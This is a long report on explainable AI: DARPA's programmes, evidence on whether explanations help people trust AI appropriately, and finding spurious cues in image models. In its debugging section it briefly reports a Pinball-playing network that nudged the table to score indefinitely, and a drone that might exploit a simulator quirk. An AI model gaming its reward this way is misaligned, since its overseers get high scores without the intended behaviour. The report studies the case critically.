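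Rudin also argued that if an explanation matched a black-box model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader usually cannot tell which. She concluded that organisations should use a readable model from the start for decisions about bail or loans. She acknowledged that such models can take more effort and expertise to build, and that companies can profit from keeping a model secret.

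Gunning and colleagues came to doubt the trade-off for a different reason. They found evidence during the programme that making a system explain itself can improve its performance. If a network must produce explanations as well as answers, the training software can reduce a combined error,

L = L_task + λ · L_explanation

where L_task measures mistakes in the answer, L_explanation measures how far the explanation is from one that a person wrote, and λ sets how much the explanation counts. A detector that got the right answer from the tarmac would have a low task error. It might still have a high explanation error, because the people who labelled the images mentioned wheels and cargo beds, and the software would push it towards features that help it describe those parts. The Berkeley driving results fit this account. The managers caution that it may not hold in all cases and that much work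 remains to find out when it does.

The gain may also come from the additional labels rather than the explanations. Writing "wheels and a cargo bed" under a picture supplies more information than writing "truck". Researchers could separate the two effects by giving a second network the same information in another form, such as outlines of the parts, without asking it to explain anything.

Rudin and the managers both reject a fixed trade-off, but their advice would lead a buyer to different choices. Nobody can read a network trained to write explanations any more than other networks, and Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations fully applies to it. Her case is strongest for the bank, where each fact about an applicant already has a clear meaning, and weaker for the vehicle detector, whose inputs are pixels. Researchers, including Rudin's group, have built image models that classify a picture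 by comparing its parts with stored examples, but a buyer would have to test whether such a model finds trucks as well as the detector does.

### Whether DARPA started the field

Explainable AI predates DARPA's programme. MYCIN printed its rules in the 1970s, and the name comes from the Army training game of 2004. Gunning and colleagues list methods that existed or were emerging when they planned the programme, including rule lists, LIME and pictures of what a network's layers respond to. In 2016, a year before DARPA's teams began work, Lipton complained that researchers used "interpretability" in too many senses.

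The programme's managers say it was a catalyst for research inside and outside the programme and provided the foundation for the field's later work. The claim that it was a catalyst is easier to defend, because DARPA paid eleven groups to combine machine learning with psychology when few computer scientists ran experiments on users, and required the groups to run such experiments on a large scale. The teams' code and papers went into a public collection that became the XAITK toolkit.

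Publication counts can show that the field grew, but not why. The surge in papers that Prentzas and colleagues found for 2022 followed both DARPA's programme and the spread of deep learning into medicine, finance and many other areas where people wanted to know what the networks were doing. Citations of the programme would also be hard to interpret, because authors often cite a well-known programme to introduce their subject, whether or not it influenced their work.

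A better test of DARPA's influence is whether other researchers adopted its distinctive practice of measuring explanations by their effect on people. By this test, its influence was limited. User studies were rare in the recent machine-learning papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, and most of the people inventing explanation methods did not adopt what Gunning and colleagues call the "gold standard". Machine-learning conferences are only part of the field, though, and researchers in human-computer interaction run many more user studies.

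### CLARA and explanation by proof

In summer 2023, DARPA brought together about 200 people from companies, universities and government for workshops on trustworthy AI, under an initiative described in its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. Two programmes announced in 2026 return to explanation in different ways.

CLARA, short for Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, returns to automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from explicit rules, as MYCIN did. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), companies usually start with a learned model, such as a large language model, and add some rule-based checks. DARPA considers this a weak safeguard. It wants researchers to combine learning and automated reasoning throughout a system, so that the system can prove its conclusions.

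In the briefing *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, programme manager Grosof (2026) defines assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability". A computer should be able to check the proof of each answer, and a subject expert without training in logic should be able to follow it. The proof must be arranged in levels so that a reader can start with the conclusion and open any step for more detail, with a limit of 10 on how far a step expands. Grosof also requires an error rate no higher than that of the best existing systems. In 2016 DARPA offered buyers a range of compromises between accuracy and explainability, but CLARA's teams are supposed to avoid the compromise.

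Grosof's example of a working proof system is a pilot that checked transactions against Regulation W, a US rule on dealings between banks and their affiliates. He worked on the pilot himself, and estimates that it was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, mostly manual work and raised about a hundredth as many false alarms. The subject suited the method well because lawyers had already written the rules down.

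Computation is a serious obstacle. A system that reasons about 600 true-or-false statements would need 2⁶⁰⁰ probabilities, more than 10¹⁸⁰, to describe every combination. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 probabilities, which a computer can handle easily. But the answers will be wrong if the groups do affect one another. Haze, for example, makes a detector more likely to miss both a truck and a school bus, so a system that treated the two errors as independent would underestimate the chance of missing both.

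Grosof's military example is a rule against attacking a target that is too close to a school bus. A proof could show a commander that the system had applied the rule and found no bus within the set distance. But the system relies on a learned detector to find buses, and if the detector missed one, the conclusion could be false even if every step of the logic was valid. CLARA aims to reduce this problem by training the learned and logical parts together, so that errors in the final answer are also used to correct the detector. Experiments are still needed to show how well this works on real images.

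The measures in Grosof's briefing require teams to show that proofs are complete, fine-grained and quick to compute, which they can do without any users. None of the measures tests whether people understand the proofs or make better decisions with them. That is a step back from the 2016 programme, because being able to read an explanation doesn't guarantee understanding it. Clancey's medical students could read MYCIN's rules without understanding their purpose. DARPA (2026) expected the new programme to start on 22 June 2026.

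### AI Forge and the causes of failure

AI Forge is a joint programme of DARPA and NSF, the US agency that funds university science, in collaboration with a centre at NIST. University teams will do the research, with access to the models and computing power of leading AI companies. The organisers set its agenda with the help of a January 2026 workshop attended by eight of those companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

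DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 guide for applicants, calls for "operational interpretability" in its section on understanding AI systems. According to the guide, many current methods show only that a certain feature was correlated with a decision. DARPA wants researchers to identify which internal mechanism caused the decision and how that mechanism will behave under stress. Anthropic's experiment of swapping "spider" for "ant" inside a model is a small example of such a causal test. DARPA wants methods that apply this principle to large systems and that operators can use to predict failures.

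Its other challenges reflect how much AI systems have changed since 2016. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, may fail because of something that happened hundreds of steps earlier. Explaining the last step will not reveal the cause. Researchers are to find ways to trace such failures without access to the model's internals, and to reconstruct an agent's goals, plans and use of tools. They are also to find ways to generate explanations for different users automatically. The guide warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and a dangerous degree of trust, so it requires continuous checks on the explanations themselves. A fifth challenge concerns how to evaluate AI systems that make scientific discoveries.

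The organisers have since narrowed this part of the programme. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the website of the programme's research forum, lists only two interpretability challenges for the second cycle, predicting emerging failures and finding their causes. The work on scientific discovery is now listed under a separate heading. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities about their interest. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results.

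In 2016 DARPA wanted an analyst to receive a recommendation with an explanation and decide whether to accept it. AI Forge also has to deal with systems that act too fast for anyone to review each decision, so its researchers want to warn operators before a system fails and give them evidence of the cause afterwards. For the vehicle detector, a heat map over one suspected truck would have suited the 2016 programme. An AI Forge team would more likely try to warn the unit that haze was about to make the detector unreliable, and to establish, after a missed convoy, whether haze was the cause.

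## Appropriate trust: whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

An analyst who reports every mark the vehicle detector makes will pass on its false alarms, and one who ignores the marks gets no benefit from the detector. Organisations adopt explainable AI partly to give their staff appropriate trust, so that they avoid both mistakes. The argument that explanations produce appropriate trust has three steps:

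1. Users often cannot tell a system's good outputs from its bad ones.
2. An explanation shows them the grounds for an output.
3. Users who see the grounds accept the good outputs and reject the bad ones.

DARPA's user studies gave no overall estimate of how much explanations help, so the evidence on each step comes mainly from other experiments.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose the detector marks 100 shapes in a busy district, of which 80 are vehicles and 20 are false alarms. An analyst decides whether to report each shape. The table gives invented results for four ways of working.

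| | Vehicles reported (of 80) | False alarms reported (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only | 64 | 8 | 76 |
| Marks with a persuasive explanation | 72 | 16 | 76 |
| Marks with an explanation that exposes errors | 72 | 4 | 88 |
| Reporting every mark | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation leads the analyst to accept 88 marks instead of 72, so she trusts the detector more, but she makes 24 mistakes either way. Without the explanation, she misses 16 vehicles and reports 8 false alarms, and with it she misses 8 and reports 16. The explanation that exposes errors leads her to accept only 76 marks, and she makes half as many mistakes.

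Researchers can measure whether people rely on AI correctly by recording their decisions before and after they see its advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people guarding drones against simulated cyber intrusions, uses two such measures. Relative positive AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative positive self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. If an explanation raises AI reliance from 60 to 80 per cent but lowers self-reliance from 70 to 40 per cent, it has made people more likely to follow the AI without making them better at judging when it is wrong.

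Questionnaires about trust cannot show this difference. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on interface design, text explanations made participants think the system was more reliable, but their trust in it fell slightly, which could easily be due to chance. Neither result shows whether they accepted the right advice. The same limit applies to Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), which surveys officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to find what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Such a survey can help a staff predict whether officers will welcome a system, but not whether they will notice its errors.

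### When users can already tell

How much help people need to rely on an AI correctly depends on how good they are at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In one experiment it discusses, people from the same pool used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on each. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers.

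The other experiments followed the same pattern. When people were better than the AI, people and AI together outperformed either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the machine's.

People who know least about a task most need help recognising a bad output, but they are also poorly placed to recognise a bad explanation. This complicates the argument that explanations help people rely on AI correctly. An experienced analyst who reads that the detector responded to "wheels and a cargo bed" can look for the wheels, but someone who has never studied aerial photographs may accept the phrase because it sounds expert.

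The need for help also depends on whether people can see the answer themselves. An analyst looking at a clear image can often see that a marked shape is a shed, but a loan officer cannot see whether an applicant will repay and may not find out for years.

### When people misread the grounds

People can misunderstand an explanation even when it faithfully shows the grounds for an output. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, review studies in which this happened even with models that are readable by design. Some participants found the formula of a linear model confusing. Others assumed that the top question in a drawing of a decision tree was the most important. Every case starts with that question, but a later one may have more influence on the output in a particular case.

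People can also believe they understand when they do not. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a study at a copying machine that used "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but no content, like asking to go first "because I have to make copies". *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which even specialists were vastly overconfident about their understanding of explanation methods they had helped to design.

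### Accepting wrong advice along with right

The claim that people make better decisions when they see an AI's grounds has the weakest support. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a problem with the studies that seemed to confirm it. In those studies, people with an AI and its explanations did better than people alone, but the AI alone would have done better still. For example, people identified deceptive reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87 per cent. In predicting people's income category, the figures were 65, 73 and 75 per cent.

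Simple arithmetic shows why such results are weak evidence that explanations help people find errors. Suppose a system is right in a share a of cases, and that rejecting a wrong output always gives the right answer. An explanation raises acceptance of right outputs by p and acceptance of wrong outputs by q. The share of correct decisions then changes by

a · p − (1 − a) · q

For the persuasive explanation in the table, this is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.40 = 0. If an explanation instead raises both acceptance rates by ten percentage points, the analyst gains 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, or six more correct decisions in every hundred, although she has become no better at telling vehicles from false alarms. When the system is accurate enough, anything that makes people accept its output more often will improve their results, even an explanation that contains no information.

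Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people were, so that following it blindly was unlikely to give the best result. They ran experiments with 1,626 users on three tasks. In two of them, users judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and in the third they answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, in the form of highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions. Some explanations came from the AI and others from human experts.

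On all three tasks, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not significantly improve performance over showing only the AI's confidence. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

An explanation of a wrong output can look much like an explanation of a right one. If the detector mistakes a shed for a truck, the heat map may cover the shed as neatly as it would cover a truck. The analyst then knows that the detector responded to the marked shape and not to the tarmac, and so has a reason to take a wrong mark seriously. Fluent text may make this worse. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which people believed plausible long explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

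These experiments provide only limited evidence about defence or banking, because the tasks needed no special knowledge and a mistake about a beer review does no harm. In a pilot study, participants asked for better explanations and were confused when the highlighted words did not seem to fit the AI's answer. Better explanations might have led to better decisions, although explanations written by experts did not solve the problem either.

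### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

In a 2024 analysis of people working with AI, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in results between experiments with explanations and those without. This held whether they compared the human-AI combination with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. The combination outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work.

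That average could combine benefits in some settings with harm in others. The experiments varied greatly, and Vaccaro and colleagues had too few to test whether explanations worked better with some kinds of AI than others. The result is good evidence that adding an explanation does not reliably help, but a particular explanation could still help a particular group.

The same researchers reached a different result for newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers on generative AI, such as large language models. People gained more from working with AI, compared with working alone, in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This result would remain significant after a simple correction for 20 comparisons, so chance is an unlikely cause.

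Two other causes are harder to exclude. First, the researchers compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used easier tasks or better models. They warn that their analysis cannot separate these influences. Second, they measured the gain against people working alone, and following the AI more often can produce such a gain whenever the AI performs better than the person. In the 54 experiments that allowed the comparison, people and AI together still did worse, by 0.35, than the better of the two alone. The researchers report a link between explanations and the gain over people alone, but none between explanations and this shortfall.

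The method is also new. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second AI model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those about full papers. It disagreed over borderline abstracts and papers whose full text it could not open. When it rechecked the figures from 30 papers, it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers caution that two models can agree and both be wrong. They also call the comparison between experiments exploratory, so the finding about explanations is a good reason to run new experiments but not to buy a product.

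### Soldiers who trust too little

Most of this research focuses on people who trust AI too much, but *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, found distrust among military personnel. As Schneier (2026) relates in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers tested a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject advice because it comes from a machine, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully.

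This is the most direct evidence that explanations change how soldiers treat a targeting recommendation. Whether they improve soldiers' decisions depends on how many of the recommendations were right. Explanations reduced under-reliance if soldiers had been rejecting sound advice, but if some of the advice was wrong, the same change could have led them to approve strikes they should have refused.

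A soldier can also be reluctant to follow a system's recommendation without under-relying on it. Suppose he considers a strike on the wrong target five times as bad as missing a real one. If a recommendation to strike is 80 per cent likely to be right, its expected benefit is 0.8 and its expected harm is 0.2 × 5 = 1, so he should refuse it. He should accept a recommendation only if it is more than 83 per cent likely to be right. A soldier who becomes more cautious as the danger to civilians grows may still understand the system's accuracy well.

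Behaviour in an experiment may also differ from behaviour in war. A reader commenting on Schneier's post asked whether the participants acted differently because they knew researchers were watching. The reader quoted the article's passage on Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to identify targets in Gaza. The passage cites press reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Soldiers who hesitate in an experiment could still approve targets quickly when they have hundreds to process and superiors expect results.

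### When explanations did help

Explanations are most likely to improve decisions when people distrust a system that is better than they are, as in the studies that Bansal and colleagues criticised. In one, people predicting dangerously low blood oxygen scored 0.66 on a standard measure of accuracy when working alone and 0.78 with an AI and its explanations. The AI alone scored 0.81. A hospital that must leave the decision to a doctor would still value the improvement, but it should compare explanations with cheaper ways to win the doctor's confidence, such as showing her the system's track record.

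One way to use this effect without encouraging blind acceptance is to show explanations only when they are needed. *Adjust for Trust* proposed giving supportive explanations only when a user's trust is low. The expected result was less under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. This approach requires a good estimate of the user's trust at each moment and assumes that low trust is a mistake. Low trust can be justified, for example when an analyst distrusts the detector on a hazy morning because she has read in its model card that it performs poorly in haze.

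Another kind of explanation helps by making an answer quick to check. Suppose a language model summarises a thousand pages of intelligence reports and states that a convoy left a depot on 4 May. If the model explains its reasoning, the analyst still has to search the reports to check the date, but if it links to the sentence that gives the date, she can check it in ten seconds. For 100 such claims, searching would take her five hours at three minutes each. Following links would take about 17 minutes, so she might check them all.

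This works even if the link does not reveal how the model produced its answer, because the analyst can check the claim against the report. However, the report may be wrong, and the check covers only what the summary includes, so a summary with perfect links can still omit a second convoy. The approach is also of little use to the loan officer, since nothing in an application can confirm that the applicant will repay.

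A pilot study by Bansal and colleagues offers some evidence that explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes by directing their attention to the relevant text. In the study, 150 online workers each judged 50 beer reviews with an AI's help. A third saw only the AI's answer and confidence, a third also saw the words supporting that answer highlighted, and the rest saw highlights for both the positive and the negative reading. Workers who saw highlights for both readings were less inclined to accept wrong answers than those who saw one-sided highlights. For example, one review opened with praise and ended with criticism. A reader who saw only the praise highlighted could easily stop there and accept the AI's mistaken "positive", while highlights for both readings drew attention to the ending.

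Workers who saw the two-sided version did slightly worse overall. In the main experiments, Bansal and colleagues tried a compromise that showed both sides only when the AI had low confidence. This seemed to move people's agreement with the AI in the right direction but did not significantly improve their final accuracy. For the vehicle detector, a comparable display might show the features that suggest a shed beside those that suggest a truck. A unit would have to test whether analysts gain more from the warning than they lose from the extra reading.

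### How seldom anyone tests explanations on people

Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory checked how often researchers test their explanation methods on people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database, searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and read the 253 papers that matched. Only 128 papers, or 0.7 per cent of the original set, had tested an explanation method on people.

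The true share is probably higher. The search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for such a test, and the search missed any paper whose abstract did not mention the test. Some of the 18,254 papers also did not need one, such as those that use explanations to make scientific discoveries. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 per cent of papers from leading machine-learning conferences, and an earlier survey of 300 conference papers, cited by Suh and colleagues, found them in one in five. The counts differ widely, but in all of them most researchers who offer an explanation method have not shown that it helps people understand the AI.

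Existing tests are often poor. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not state how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students in place of the pilots, doctors or security specialists the system was meant for. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained obvious mistakes.

A 2025 CSET review found that researchers evaluating explanations in recommendation systems, which suggest things such as films or products, strongly favoured tests of correctness over tests of effectiveness. Correctness tests check whether a system meets its designers' specification, while effectiveness tests check whether it works as intended in the real world. For the vehicle detector, a correctness test might confirm that every heat map appears within a minute and passes the deletion test. An effectiveness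 test would measure whether analysts with heat maps report fewer false alarms.

Both kinds of test are necessary, because a heat map that fails the deletion test is not worth showing to analysts. But a supplier's map can pass every correctness test and still make analysts more likely to accept the system's mistakes. CSET cautions that its findings may not apply to other areas of research, and advises governments to invest in evaluation standards and in staff who can judge the quality of evaluations. Researchers are also trying to make user tests easier to repeat. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly describe a 2025 seminar where participants worked on experimental designs that others could reuse.

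### What volunteers can show about analysts

Researchers can recruit many online volunteers cheaply, which helps them detect the often small differences between explanations. These volunteers are good enough for testing whether a display is confusing. Studies with them can also disprove a general claim, as when Bansal and colleagues found that people who see an explanation do not necessarily reject bad advice.

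As in DARPA's studies, results from volunteers are a poor guide to how well an explanation will work for a trained analyst. Skill strongly affects how people combine their judgment with a machine's. An analyst may also use the same detector for months and learn how it usually behaves, while a volunteer uses an unfamiliar one for half an hour. That experience could make the analyst better at catching errors or more complacent, so an employer cannot tell whether to adjust the volunteers' results up or down.

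The two meta-analyses do not settle how large the difference is. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant, but in the 2026 analysis online workers gained less from AI than other people did. Sokol and Vogt note that tests with real experts doing real tasks can give very different results from simplified tests.

Researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar background, as Defense One (2026) reported. One of their questions was whether the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty AI advice. Cadets are closer to the intended users than online workers are, but few have worked as analysts. The comparison also concerned trust in automated advice, not the effect of explanations.

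A unit could test this for its own detector using archived images in which it already knows what was on the ground. If 20 analysts each judged 100 marks, half of them with heat maps, and a fifth of the marks were false alarms, the unit would have 200 decisions about false alarms from each group. That is enough to detect a change of about 14 percentage points in how often analysts accept a false alarm, provided the decisions are independent. They would not be fully independent, because a careless analyst would misjudge many images, so the unit could reliably detect only a larger change.

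## Debugging: finding out what a model has really learned

A heat map that makes no sense may only confuse an analyst, who has a minute or so to decide whether to accept a doubtful detection, but it may give an engineer the first clue to a fault. The engineer can then run the detector again on altered images, look for the same error in a hundred other images and retrain the model.

### Why a good test score is not enough

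Developers usually split one collection of images at random, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training images. But a model may also rely on a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the collection but not in use. The test does not reveal this, because the test images contain the cue too.

Suppose the vehicle detector's developers hold back 1,000 test images:

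| | Road in the picture | No road |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 480 | 20 |
| No vehicle | 40 | 460 |

A program that looked only for roads, and reported a vehicle whenever it found one, would be right in 480 + 460 = 940 cases, or 94 per cent. In a district where half the vehicles are off the road and half the empty images show a road, the same program would be right only half the time.

Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was picking up slight changes in the questioner's expression and failed when he could not see the person's face. Engineers test image models in much the same way, by hiding part of the picture.

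### Covering the truck, then the road

In an invented example, an aerial image shows a truck on a paved road. A detector that marks anything scoring above 0.50 gives the truck a score of 0.90. When a tester covers the truck with a grey patch, the score falls only to 0.85. When she covers the road instead, it falls to 0.30.

Hiding the truck therefore lowers the detector's score by 0.05, while hiding the road lowers it by 0.60, so the detector is responding to the road. It still reports a vehicle when the truck is covered, and it misses a visible truck when the road is covered.

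Before she tells the developers, the tester should make sure the patches themselves did not cause the drop in the score. The road fills much more of the picture than the truck, so she covers an equally large piece of field and checks that the score stays near 0.90. She also covers the road with grass instead of grey, in case the detector reacts to the outline of the patch. She then repeats these tests on a few dozen other images.

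A model can sensibly rely on roads to some extent, since vehicles are often on them and a human analyst uses the same knowledge. But the analyst would not report a truck on an empty road.

### From a suspicion to a repair

The tester now has a testable hypothesis. If the detector relies on roads, it should mark empty roads and miss vehicles on grass. The original test set contains only 60 such images, so she collects 200 of each kind of scene. The results below are invented.

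| 200 images of each kind | Marked before retraining | Marked after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle on a road | 190 | 182 |
| Vehicle off the road | 50 | 166 |
| Empty road | 120 | 20 |
| No vehicle and no road | 4 | 10 |

The detector is right on 516 of the 800 images before retraining and on 718 afterwards. At these rates it would score about 93 per cent on the original test set both times. Developers who looked only at that score would miss the fault, and would also conclude that the repair had achieved nothing.

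The most direct repair is to add training images of vehicles in fields and of roads without vehicles. If new flights to collect them aren't possible, developers can paste vehicles onto other backgrounds, though the network may then learn to detect the pasted edges. They can also change the training itself, for example by penalising the network whenever its heat map highlights the wrong part of the picture.

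Another method trains the network to ignore a specified cue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction from which a chest X-ray was taken, which can reveal something about the patient's circumstances without showing any disease. The retrained model did better on X-rays from outside hospitals than both a standard model and earlier methods for handling such cues.

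The retest needs new images, because the developers have already used the 800 images to guide their work. The tester should also cover the truck and the road again, because the network may have switched from relying on roads to relying on the shadows that vehicles cast. It would then pass every test about roads but fail on overcast days, when shadows are faint or absent.

### A photographer's tag and a hospital's token

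The clearest documented case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers compared two image classifiers, a deep network and an older Fisher vector classifier, on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses very well in the standard test. To see why, the researchers used a method that traces the output score back through the model and assigns each pixel a share of it.

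The deep network's heat map highlighted the horse and rider. The older model's map centred on the bottom left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags. The heat map suggested that the older model relied on the tag, and the team confirmed this by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the older model's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the deep network's hardly moved. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's classification changed from "car" to "horse".

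The same team examined a network that had learned the video game Pinball by trial and error and scored better than people. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers. The network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball passed over a scoring switch indefinitely. Such nudging would make a real pinball machine shut off. A drone trained in a simulator could similarly get an excellent score by exploiting a quirk of the simulator.

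In the best-known medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figure was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.

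The network had probably learned to tell the institutions apart. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of Mount Sinai's X-rays but 1.2 per cent of NIH's, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would score 0.861. Within each institution, where knowing the source of an X-ray doesn't help, the network scored only 0.805 and 0.733.

Zech and colleagues tested the idea by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. In each group, 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia. When the rate was the same at both institutions, the network scored 0.739 on their X-rays and 0.732 on Indiana's. When the rate was 9.9 per cent for Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent for NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. As the difference between the rates grew, the network's score rose on X-rays from the two institutions and fell on those from Indiana.

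The study's heat maps highlight a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right. However, these maps come from a separate network that the researchers trained to identify the hospital, which it did for over 99.9 per cent of images from the two institutions. They show that an X-ray can be used to identify its hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used the token. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the institution with near certainty.

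### The army tanks

In the most famous story about a spurious cue, as the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told it in 2008, US Army researchers trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

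There is little reason to believe this story. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, which collects versions going back to 1992, concludes that the event probably never happened. What the network detects varies between versions, from the angle of the shadows to how the film was developed. The tanks may be hidden American ones, Soviet ones in satellite pictures, or plywood dummies.

*Detecting Tanks* (2015) quotes the 1992 text by Dreyfus, in which the tanks were photographed on the sunny day and the empty woods on the cloudy one. That text introduces the story as a "legend". Dreyfus repeated the passage almost word for word in a book the same year, but left out "legend". Neither version gives a source. Such a project would have employed many people, but none has come forward to describe it.

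The tank story may have grown out of a remark at a conference in the 1960s. According to *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin heard about an early tank-recognition network and asked whether it had merely learned a difference in the photographs. The researchers had built their dataset to avoid this problem. The work later became classified, so nobody can rule out that something similar happened, but a trainer who wants an example can use the source tag on the horse images instead.

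In a civilian example, Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately trained a bad network that told wolves from dogs by detecting snow, to find out whether people would notice. Almost all of them did once they saw LIME's explanations. This story has changed in a similar way, and people often leave out that the flaw was deliberate.

### Who debugs with explanations

Engineers have been the main users of explanations in companies. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. Around 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs. One hoped explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken".

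The other 30 or so worked at organisations that had tried explanations. Most explained single outputs, usually by estimating how much each input contributed, and mostly for engineers who were checking a model before release. Bhatt and colleagues tabulate eight uses, five of which served engineers. The other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none of the eight served the people the model made decisions about.

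Organisations kept explanations in-house partly because the explanations often contradicted what experts believed, sometimes as a result of the model learning a spurious cue. Such a contradiction gives an engineer a reason to investigate the model, but the explanation would be alarming or useless to a bank's customer. Other obstacles were the time some explanations took to compute and the risk that they would leak private data. Some interviewees also said that pressure from executives had turned explanation into a formality.

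Many of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a body that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than most. The interviews also took place before large language models became widespread. The more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests that practitioners still value the tools and lack ways to check them, but it does not show how many use them for debugging.

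### What the Pentagon's testers run

The US Defense Department has put saliency maps into its standard test software. Kitware developed the XAITK toolkit with money from DARPA and the Air Force, then added it to the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which builds test software for the whole department. According to Kitware, military programmes had been developing their own test tools, which were often incompatible. In November 2024 Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue the work.

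A tester using XAITK on a detector loads the model and some images, chooses how many masks to apply and how coarse to make them, and gets slides with a heat map for each detection. A person still has to interpret the maps, and two features that checkmaite's guide describes could mislead someone looking for a spurious cue. With too few masks, a map can highlight a patch of background that happened to be uncovered whenever the vehicle was. The colour scale also changes from map to map, so a bright red road in one image may matter less than a pale one in another.

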